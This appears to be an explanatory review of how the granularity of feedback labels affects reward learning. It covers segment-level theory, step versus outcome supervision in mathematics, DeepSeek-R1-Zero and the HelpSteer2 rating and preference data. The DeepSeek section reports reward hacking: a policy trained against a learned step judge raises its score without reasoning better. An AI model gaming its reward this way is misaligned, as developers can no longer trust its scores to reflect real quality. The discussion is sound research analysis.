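Du and colleagues measure learning by regret. The shortfall in each episode is the total reward the best possible policy would earn on average, minus what the learner's current policy earns on average. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all $K$ episodes. In their results regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as the learner practises, and a method with twice the regret needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

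### Yes/no labels and the flat end of the sigmoid

After each episode, the algorithm for yes/no labels estimates every reward from all the labels so far. It then adds random noise to the estimates, with more noise where it has less data, and follows whichever policy is best under the noisy estimates. The noise makes the learner try actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

Du and colleagues prove that this algorithm's regret is at most

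$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)\sqrt{K}$$

multiplied by factors that grow much more slowly than the exponential. They also prove a lower bound, meaning a level of regret that no algorithm can beat on the hardest problems:

$$\Omega\!\left(\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,m\,K}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $c_0$ can be arbitrarily small if $K$ is large enough. The exponential factor therefore comes from the labels, and a better algorithm can't remove it. If the learner must also discover which states its actions lead to, the upper bound has an additional term, but the exponential factor remains.

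The cause is the shape of the sigmoid. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, with slope

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{e^{x}+e^{-x}+2}$$

Suppose that $H r_{\max} = 8$, so a perfect episode earns 8. A rater who gives one label per episode rejects about 3 in 10,000 episodes from a policy that earns 8 and about 9 in 10,000 from a policy that earns 7, so the rater approves nearly every episode from both. If the rater labels four parts instead, each part earns 2 under the better policy and 1.75 under the worse one. The rater now rejects 12% of the better policy's parts and 15% of the worse one's, a difference that a learner can detect with a reasonable amount of data.

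| Parts per episode | Reward of a perfect part | Chance of a thumbs-up | Slope of the sigmoid | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 1.6 |

Going from one part to four divides the exponential factor by about 20, but it also uses four times as many labels per episode. The lower bound contains $\sqrt{m}$ as well as the exponential. With both included and the small correction $c_0$ left out, four parts need about 100 times fewer episodes than one part and about 25 times fewer labels. Eight parts need a quarter fewer episodes than four but almost 50% more labels. So in this example, four parts need the fewest labels and eight need the fewest episodes. These figures are only a rough guide, since the upper bound depends on $m$ in other ways too.

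The $\sqrt{m}$ is there because very short parts have the opposite problem, and their labels are close to random. With 100 parts, a perfect part earns 0.08 and gets a thumbs-up 52% of the time, while a part that earns nothing gets one 50% of the time.

Du and colleagues also ran simulations with 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and 30,000 episodes, and regret fell rapidly as they increased the number of parts. With their settings, the exponential factor is 3.5 at 20 parts and about 70 billion at one part. Actual regret can't grow that much, because a learner can never lose more in an episode than the worst policy does. The simulations confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. The simulated rater also followed exactly the formula the algorithm assumes, which a human rater would not.

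### Numerical labels

With numerical labels, Du and colleagues' upper bound on regret is about $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\sqrt{HK}$, and $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. The lower bound, $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|HK}$, doesn't contain $m$.

There is a simple reason for this result, though they call it surprising. Sum labels don't saturate, so an episode that earns 8 and one that earns 7 get labels that differ by 1 on average, however long the episodes are. A learner that receives four part-sums can add them up to get the whole-episode label, so all it gains is knowing which quarter earned what. It can recover most of that from the totals of many different episodes, much as a shopper can work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the total. Du and colleagues explain the result in terms of uncertainty. More parts give more observations, but each covers fewer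 steps, and the two effects cancel when the goal is to predict an episode's total.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) contains a similar result for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. If the recordings cover the relevant situations well, labels for each step have no inherent statistical advantage over episode totals.

The proof is less tight than the headline result suggests. The upper bound contains $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ and the lower bound only its square root, so more parts could still reduce regret by up to roughly that square root. That is a factor of about four in Du and colleagues' simulation for numerical labels, which had 3 states and 5 actions. In the simulation, regret stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

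The result also assumes an error at each step. A human rater might instead make an error of about the same size on every label, however long the part. In that case, rating the episode in four parts and adding up the labels would double the error in the total, compared with one label for the whole episode.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies scores with a handful of levels, which are finer than a yes or no but coarser than a sum. Du and colleagues don't cover such scores.

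### Larger problems and unequal parts

Du and colleagues' proofs are for tabular problems, in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair. This is impractical when there are millions of states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe each state-action pair by $d$ known features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to estimate only $d$ weights, however many states there are.

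Both findings carried over. For yes/no labels, the new lower bound is $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)\, d\sqrt{Km}$ and no longer needs the correction $c_0$. For numerical labels, the upper and lower bounds are both $d\sqrt{HK}$, up to logarithmic factors. This closes the gap left by the tabular proof, at least for the hardest problems with linear rewards.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether a learner could do better with unequal parts. Their algorithm can choose where to cut after it has seen the episode, but before it receives any labels. In the bound they prove, a part of length $\ell$ contributes

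$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

to a sum whose square root multiplies the regret. Because the exponential grows so quickly, one long part costs more than several short ones save. Take the episode worth 8 again and cut it into four. Equal parts worth 2 each give a sum of about 38. If one part is worth 5 and the others 1 each, the sum is about 166, and this term alone makes the bound about twice as large. For a fixed number of parts, equal lengths minimise it.

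In simulations with four and six parts, equal cuts gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven. But Liu and colleagues have no lower bound for this case, and they leave open whether equal parts are actually best or only best under their method of proof. The bound uses length as a stand-in for reward because it assumes that every step might earn the maximum. A learner that knew some stretch of the episode was unimportant could presumably leave it as one long part with little added regret.

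### Where the assumptions fail

The exponential penalty on long parts is a worst case. In the problem that Du and colleagues use to prove it, every step earns either the maximum reward or slightly less, so the total reward for every long part falls at the flat end of the sigmoid. If good and bad steps cancel out, the total stays near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, and a single label for the whole episode can be informative. A rater who gives a thumbs-up to anything better than usual would have much the same effect.

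*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a binary label that is either 0 or $H$ and whose average equals the episode's total reward. The probability of $H$ rises linearly with the total, so the curve has no flat end, and the error bound for labels of this kind grows polynomially in $H$, not exponentially. The loss in Du and colleagues' model therefore seems to come from the curve that links rewards to labels, not from the yes/no form of the labels.

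The finding that more parts barely help with numerical labels does not hold for every problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step problem in which each step's reward is a curved function of $d$ features. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with $d$ for a learner that sees only the total, but with $d^2$ for existing algorithms that see a reward for each step. The paper also proves that totals are enough when the policies considered all visit a limited range of situations, whatever the shape of the reward. So totals can fail badly, but only when the rewards are complicated and the policies visit a wide range of situations.

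Both of Du and colleagues' results also assume that an episode's value is the sum of its parts. In a chain of reasoning, one wrong step can spoil everything after it. For such chains, the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that step labels require about 6.7 times fewer examples when the chain has 20 steps. People also may not judge a part by its summed reward. In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), two short stretches of behaviour both earn −2, but one follows the best possible route and the other leaves the agent much further from its goal. The researchers suspect that most readers would prefer the first, which a model based on summed reward can't explain.

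Preferences differ from thumbs-up labels because the sigmoid takes the gap between two outputs. If one episode earns 8 and another 7, the gap is 1, and a rater prefers the better one about 73% of the time. This gap falls on the steep part of the curve, even though both episodes are long. Preferences reach the flat end only when one output is far better than the other. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) must allow for such pairs in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with the square of the inverse slope. They show that comparing single actions instead of whole episodes replaces the total reward with a quantity that can be much smaller.

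### From episodes to written answers

None of these proofs covers language models, so applying the results to them is an inference. If a written answer is an episode and each token is a step, then every distinct beginning of a text is a separate state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token texts, so a bound that grows with the number of states is too large to be useful. Liu and colleagues' version avoids counting states, but it needs features known in advance and a reward linear in them.

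The point about flat ends probably also applies to yes/no criteria on long answers. Suppose that each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a factual error, independently of the others. A 50-sentence answer then fails the question "is everything here correct?" 99.5% of the time. If a better policy halves the error rate, its answers still fail 92% of the time. The mechanism is different, since a single error makes the whole answer fail, but the label is similarly uninformative. Labels on each sentence would show the error rate falling from 10% to 5%.

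For numerical scores, the theory and the toxicity experiment seem to disagree. The sentence rewards in that experiment added up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so Du and colleagues' result implies that the extra detail should have made little difference. A likely explanation is that their bounds describe what a learner can achieve when it fits its reward estimates to every label it has received. PPO instead updates the policy from recent samples and uses an imperfect value model to assign credit to tokens, so a reward that arrives soon after the tokens that earned it can help even if it adds almost no information.

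## Step labels against whole-solution labels in mathematics

In mathematics, the usual holistic label marks the final answer right or wrong, rather than recording a preference between two solutions. Researchers call training on these labels outcome supervision. Process supervision trains on a label for each step of the reasoning. Comparing the two still helps in choosing between holistic and fine-grained labels, because an outcome label gives one judgment on the whole solution, while step labels show where it goes wrong. Mathematics is also a hard test for step labels because the holistic label is so reliable. A program can check a numerical answer automatically and rarely gets it wrong, whereas the preference reward model in the long-answer experiment was barely better than chance.

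### Similar answers, fewer wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with whole-solution labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The study used a 70-billion-parameter language model, 7,118 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Final-answer error is the share of test problems a model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated it from 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

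The researchers trained one policy using only feedback on whether its final answers were right. They showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process for up to five rounds. They trained another policy to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which demonstrate every step. At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its most common answer became its final answer.

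The researchers also trained two reward models to weight these votes. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect.

| Policy learned from | Votes weighted by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
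|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Nothing | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Nothing | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer error rates were similar across training methods, but the policy trained on final-answer correctness made more reasoning mistakes on the way to right answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. That policy correctly worked out six masks a day, then claimed that there are two days in a day and multiplied to get the right answer, 12.

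The reasoning error rate is noisy. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator were enough.

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of the labels. Their results are nearly the same, with a gap in final-answer error of about nine problems out of 1,319. The process reward model also had the advantage of learning from both kinds of label, because the researchers had few step labels and began its training from the finished outcome reward model.

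The outcome reward model did well because its predictions tracked whether the steps were correct, even though it was trained on final-answer verdicts. They agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time and with the verdicts only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. Training the answer-only policy on this reward model's scores instead of directly on the verdicts reduced its reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any step labels. The researchers warn that these results may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

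Outcome supervision needed only the final answer to each problem, which is one to four tokens, while a written solution takes hundreds. For the process reward model, annotators judged 1,560 of the policy's solutions to 530 problems, which produced 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model trained on 96 solutions per problem, or about 683,000 in total, and a program graded all of them.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision reaches similar final-answer error to process supervision with less labelling. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the same result as process supervision reaching similar error with less data. The descriptions differ because whole-solution labels took less human work, while step labels covered far fewer solutions. The process reward model's head start weakens Lightman and colleagues' version.

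### Harder problems and 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. A model built from GPT-4, called the generator, wrote solutions with one step per line. Human labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps such as valid but unhelpful ones. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

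To keep the comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels fair, the researchers had labelers stop at the first negative step for nearly all of the data. On a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, because every step is right. On an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where the first one is.

The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Between rounds of labelling, the researchers retrained their process reward model and chose solutions to label that it scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since it must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. As a result, only 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

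The outcome reward model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as the process reward model had, and a program checked the answers. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08, so one doubtful step is enough to make the whole score low.

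To compare the reward models, Lightman and colleagues had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's answer. The process reward model's choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model's on 72.4%, a gap of 29 problems. The most common answer was correct on 69.6%. The gap between the reward models widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores highly.

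The process reward model also did better than the outcome reward model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing from 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

The reward models in this comparison were trained on different solutions and different amounts of data, and people labelled one set while a program labelled the other. Lightman and colleagues say the comparison is not ideal for judging the two kinds of supervision, and they ran a smaller experiment to fix that.

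### Separating location from lucky answers

Collecting human labels for every variant would have cost too much, so in the smaller experiment the large process reward model took the labelers' place. A generator with about 200 times less pre-training compute wrote up to 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large model, up to the first step that it judged wrong;
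- one verdict per solution from the large model, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one verdict per solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every data size. The large model's verdicts clearly beat the final-answer check, mainly because the large model can reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which the check accepts. The step labels come from the same judgments as the large model's verdicts, so the gap between those two measures the value of knowing where the mistake is.

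One problem in the paper asks for the sum of the distinct prime factors of $A$, the sum of the divisors of 500. The generator correctly found that $A$ is 1,092 and began to factor it, but in step 11 it divided 91 by 3, got 31, and went on to answer 36 instead of 25. Step labels mark ten steps as good and one as bad. The outcome reward model instead trains on the label "incorrect" at every token, including those in the ten good steps. To learn that only the division was at fault, it has to train on many other solutions in which similar steps lead to right answers.

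Harder problems make this worse. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, "incorrect" is the expected verdict and provides almost no information, much as the theory of rating in parts predicts for a yes/no label on a long episode. A separate problem is that flawed solutions can reach the right answer by luck. Every step of the face-mask solution would be labeled "correct", so a reward model trained on final answers learns to approve its false claim that a day contains two days.

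Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's verdicts the fairer baseline, since MATH probably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers. But their experiment is also biased, because the labeler was itself a process reward model. The small model trained on step labels was therefore copying a teacher of the same kind, and that teacher was probably more consistent than people are.

The trend across data sizes may also explain the near tie on GSM8K. A little process supervision gave similar results to a lot of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues compared roughly those amounts. Step labels were also about 2.6 times as efficient per labelled solution when labelers were given convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones.

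### Large-scale training without step labels

In all their experiments, Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed and used the reward models only to choose among its solutions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to consider what happens when a policy trains against the labels for a long time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason from checkable final answers alone, after the developers had tried step-level reward models and dropped them.

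The policy started from a 671-billion-parameter language model that had only learned to predict text. It wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program rewarded each for a correct answer and for following a simple format. For mathematics the program compared the answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. The training algorithm then turned each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which decides how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that solution:

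$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all follow the format, each right solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That number applies to every step in the solution, good or bad. If all 16 are wrong, they tie, and the policy learns nothing about accuracy from that question. Step labels could still separate a nearly correct attempt from one that is far off.

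The signal is crude, but no one has to read the solutions to produce it. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as in PRM800K. The share of problems solved on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions also grew much longer, as the policy increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

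DeepSeek's early attempts to train 7- and 16-billion-parameter models this way brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters and up.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy trained against a learned step judge will inevitably find ways to raise its score without reasoning better (reward hacking), and retraining the judge to keep up takes more computing power and complicates training. Like Lightman and colleagues, DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, but it concluded that they helped too little during large-scale training to justify the extra computation and complexity.

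DeepSeek made the failed attempt early in the project, and its brief account includes no measurements. DeepSeek also cautions that the failure doesn't show the method can't work.

Only the first two reasons concern step labels as such. Reward hacking affects any learned judge, and DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they were trained on steps or outcomes. It did use a preference reward model to make a later model, DeepSeek-R1, more helpful, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training risked reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes step labels from learned judges. It argues that a learned step judge brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed, and proposes having a program check the steps instead.

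The success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence for labels that a policy can't easily fool, and weaker evidence against detailed ones. Lightman and colleagues could get such good results from a learned judge because their generator was fixed. Their process reward model made mistakes, such as accepting a solution that counted 5 ways to swap coloured balls where there were 10. A fixed generator produces such errors only by chance, but a policy trained on the model's scores would learn to produce more of them.

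Grading answers also gave DeepSeek little control over the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To correct the mixing in DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, a criterion label that a program can compute. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

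### Comparisons at equal cost

Comparisons of step labels and whole-solution labels at the same labelling cost are hard to find, because research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on making step labels cheaper. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls the reliance on human labels or known answers the main obstacle to using step labels at scale. Its method has a model check each step several times and combines the results into a label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a model that picks out the solutions containing the steps it is least certain about and sends only those to a stronger model for labelling. It scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, at an estimated 6% of the usual annotation cost. That result compares ways of making step labels and does not include whole-solution labels.

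Other methods derive step labels from final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from each step many times and judges the step by how often the continuations reach the known answer. PRIME, a later method, learns step rewards from verdicts on whole solutions and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's new solutions. Both need only the human input that outcome supervision needs, one known answer per problem, but they use more compute. The survey reports that automatically generated step labels can still be less accurate than human ones.

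*SPARE* (2025) compared reward models trained on about 40,000 examples with either automatically made step labels or outcome labels, so the training sets were equal in size, though not necessarily in cost. The process reward models sometimes did worse than the outcome ones when a solution was scored by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores, the methods Lightman and colleagues used. Using only the last step's score worked best. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the choice between the lowest score and the product changed the result by less than one percentage point. An advantage for step labels can therefore depend on how a developer combines the step scores.

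*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step rewards, answer rewards and mixtures of the two on GSM8K with small models. The step rewards take much more work to supply because they require a full worked solution for every problem, while the answer rewards require only a number.

Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels and whole-solution labels would cost about the same if no answer key existed, because a labeler judging a solution would have to read until the first mistake, and marking its position would take almost no extra time. If so, their small experiment, in which step labels did better, is close to a comparison at equal cost. When problems have an answer key, a developer can get millions of whole-solution labels for the price of a small set of human step labels.

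## Attribute ratings against preferences on the same HelpSteer2 responses

The step-label experiments in mathematics mostly compared labels on different solutions and in different amounts. NVIDIA researchers came closer to a matched comparison, using chat answers from the HelpSteer2 data set. The same annotators scored each answer on five attributes and then chose the better answer in each pair. Reward models trained on either kind of label were about equally accurate when they started from a large model, but training on the ratings worked much better with small models.

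### Five attributes, and a policy that takes requests

The first HelpSteer data set, from 2023, has about 37,000 answers. One contractor rated each of them from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, or how well the answer does what the user wanted;
- correctness, which includes completeness;
- coherence, or how clear the answer is;
- complexity, or how advanced it is;
- verbosity, or how long it is for what the user asked.

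The contractors had to pass the tests described in *HelpSteer* (2023) before they started, and they worked from written definitions and examples. The successor, HelpSteer2, has 10,679 prompts with two answers each, and three to five people rated every answer.

Helpfulness is really a holistic label. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 4 means the answer fully serves the spirit of the request, a 2 means it partly helps but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it is useless. The other four attributes are criterion labels. A 3 for correctness, for example, allows a small omission but no false information, while a 2 means the answer mixes right and wrong claims.

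NVIDIA collected the ratings for SteerLM, a method that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023. SteerLM first trains a model on human ratings to predict an answer's attribute scores, then uses it to score a large collection of existing answers. Next, it trains the policy to write each answer given the prompt and that answer's scores. After training, a user can add the scores they want to the prompt, such as 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the policy writes the kind of answer that had those scores in training. Changing the scores requires no retraining, whereas the long-answer experiment needed a new training run for every setting of its reward weights.

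This control is limited by the range of examples in the training data. HelpSteer2's answers average 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so a policy trained on them has few incoherent examples to learn from and can learn little about what the lower scores mean. SteerLM also did poorly on some kinds of task when its ratings came from Open Assistant, an earlier volunteer-built data set. In response, HelpSteer drew many of its prompts from those tasks.

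Later work uses the attributes as targets in other ways. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns HelpSteer2's ratings into many profiles of what a person might want and tests how well a model can steer toward each. *ORBIT* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to make its answers more helpful, coherent and concise. It finds the adjustments from pairs of contrasting prompts without using the human ratings, so this kind of control may not require rating thousands of answers.

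### Two kinds of label in one sitting

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the preferences that annotators had recorded alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After scoring both answers, each annotator chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in writing. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, a rule meant to force them to look closely at small differences.

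The guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were supposed to use "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ on the first two, while "much better" suited pairs where one answer was right and the other wrong. If everything else was equal, they were supposed to choose the shorter answer. These preferences were therefore also based on several criteria, but annotators weighed the criteria privately and recorded only their overall preference.

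For each pair, the researchers coded the verdicts from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and rounded their average. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining verdicts differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.88 after this filtering. Much of the rise is automatic, since the filter removes conflicting verdicts. For the filtered helpfulness ratings, agreement was 0.79.

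Preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two answers. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is nicer to read.

### Four ways to turn the labels into a loss

All the reward models in the main comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. To learn from ratings, the model reads a prompt and one answer and predicts a score $\hat{s}_k$ for each attribute $k$. Training reduces the squared distance to the human rating $s_k$, averaged over the $K$ attributes:

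$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

Training on attribute ratings is ordinary regression. If annotators gave an answer a 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the squared-error loss is 0.25. If it predicts 1, the loss is 4. The loss depends on one answer at a time, and predictions stay on the annotators' scale, so a predicted 3 means "mostly helpful." To rank two answers, a developer who uses all five attributes has to combine the five predictions with weights.

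For the preference models, let $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better." Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

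The plain loss ignores the strength. The margin loss uses it as a distance that the preferred answer's score should be ahead by, while the scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by it, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. For such a pair the losses are:

| Gap $\Delta$ that the model predicts | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
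| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is still 2.13 when the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 1. Wang and colleagues suspect that a loss this high can push the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss stays below 1 for that pair and is the largest of the three when the model gets the ranking badly wrong. They also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation errors, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences, to which it gives the least weight.

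### Scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues used RewardBench, a test with 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The overall result is the average of the scores in four categories: Chat (good answers against bad ones), Chat-Hard (great answers against good ones), Safety (when to refuse), and Reasoning (right and wrong solutions in mathematics and code).

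| Labels used for training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness, then preferences with plain loss | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness, then preferences with margin loss | 93.0 | 83.8 |
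| Helpfulness, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Among the models trained only on preferences, using preference strength raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7 with the scaled loss, which weights each pair by its strength. Using the same strengths as margins gave no gain, so the benefit of the finer label depended on the loss. The gain from the scaled loss narrowed the gap to the model trained on helpfulness ratings from 1.5 points to 0.3.

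The four criterion ratings did not improve the overall ranking. The five-attribute model finished 0.6 points behind the helpfulness-only model on RewardBench, even though the researchers tried all weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the ones that scored best on RewardBench itself. That search included giving helpfulness all the weight, so learning the other attributes did not improve the model's helpfulness predictions either. The five-attribute model was ahead on Chat-Hard, but only by about 6 of the category's 456 pairs.

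The annotators' written explanations suggest why the other ratings added so little. A language model sorted the explanations by topic and found that 78% discussed helpfulness and 61% correctness, but only 30% discussed coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. A helpfulness rating probably includes most of what annotators thought about correctness.

The best results came from combining the two holistic labels. Training on helpfulness first and then on preferences with the scaled loss gave 93.7. Extrapolation, which moved the model's parameters further in the direction that the preference training had taken them, raised this to 94.1, the highest score on the public leaderboard at the time. Training in the reverse order, on preferences and then on helpfulness, gave 92.2, which is worse than helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in scale, since a preference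 model's scores can run from about −35 to 5 and the ratings run from 0 to 4.

A control experiment tested whether the improvement came from the preferences or just from a second round of training. It used artificial preferences derived from the helpfulness ratings for the second round. The model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 from which it started, so the real preferences contained information that subtracting one rating from the other does not recover.

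A small test with policies also favored the real preferences over the artificial ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each set by direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges answers with a correction for length, the policy trained on real preferences scored 40.4 and the one trained on artificial preferences scored 32.6. On Arena-Hard, they scored 52.8 and 47.7. Before this training, the model scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 55.7 on Arena-Hard, so even the real preferences made it slightly worse on Arena-Hard. The training algorithm had a far larger effect than either label. With the 94.1 reward model, PPO reached 58.6 on Arena-Hard and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, reached 85.0.

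### Written reasons taught less than the bare choice

The explanations are the most detailed labels in the data set, at about 100 words each. A Llama model was trained to read a prompt and both answers, write the annotator's explanation, and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained on up to three explanations per pair, with a second copy of each pair in the opposite order, and 86.1 when trained on one explanation per pair.

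Training on a single sentence that names the winner, sometimes with a reason, gave a score of 88.4, while training on only the choice, "1" or "2," gave 90.0. The score rose as the researchers removed detail. They think the model may learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They also note that the explanations were free-form and the data set was small, and that more structured comments could give a different result.

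The bare choice contains the same information as a plain preference, but the model that learned it by reading both answers scored 90.0, while the plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5. Changing only the training method made as large a difference as some changes of label did, so the 88.1 is hard to interpret as evidence about written reasons in general. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used a different method of learning from the text and found the opposite, with its critique-trained reward model producing the better policy.

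### How much the gaps can support

Most of the differences on RewardBench are tiny. If its pairs are treated as a random sample, the standard error of one overall score is about half a point, so a gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. The small gaps are even weaker evidence because the researchers selected their models on the same benchmark. For each setup, they tried three learning rates, scored up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench, and reported the best. They also tuned the extrapolation distance on RewardBench.

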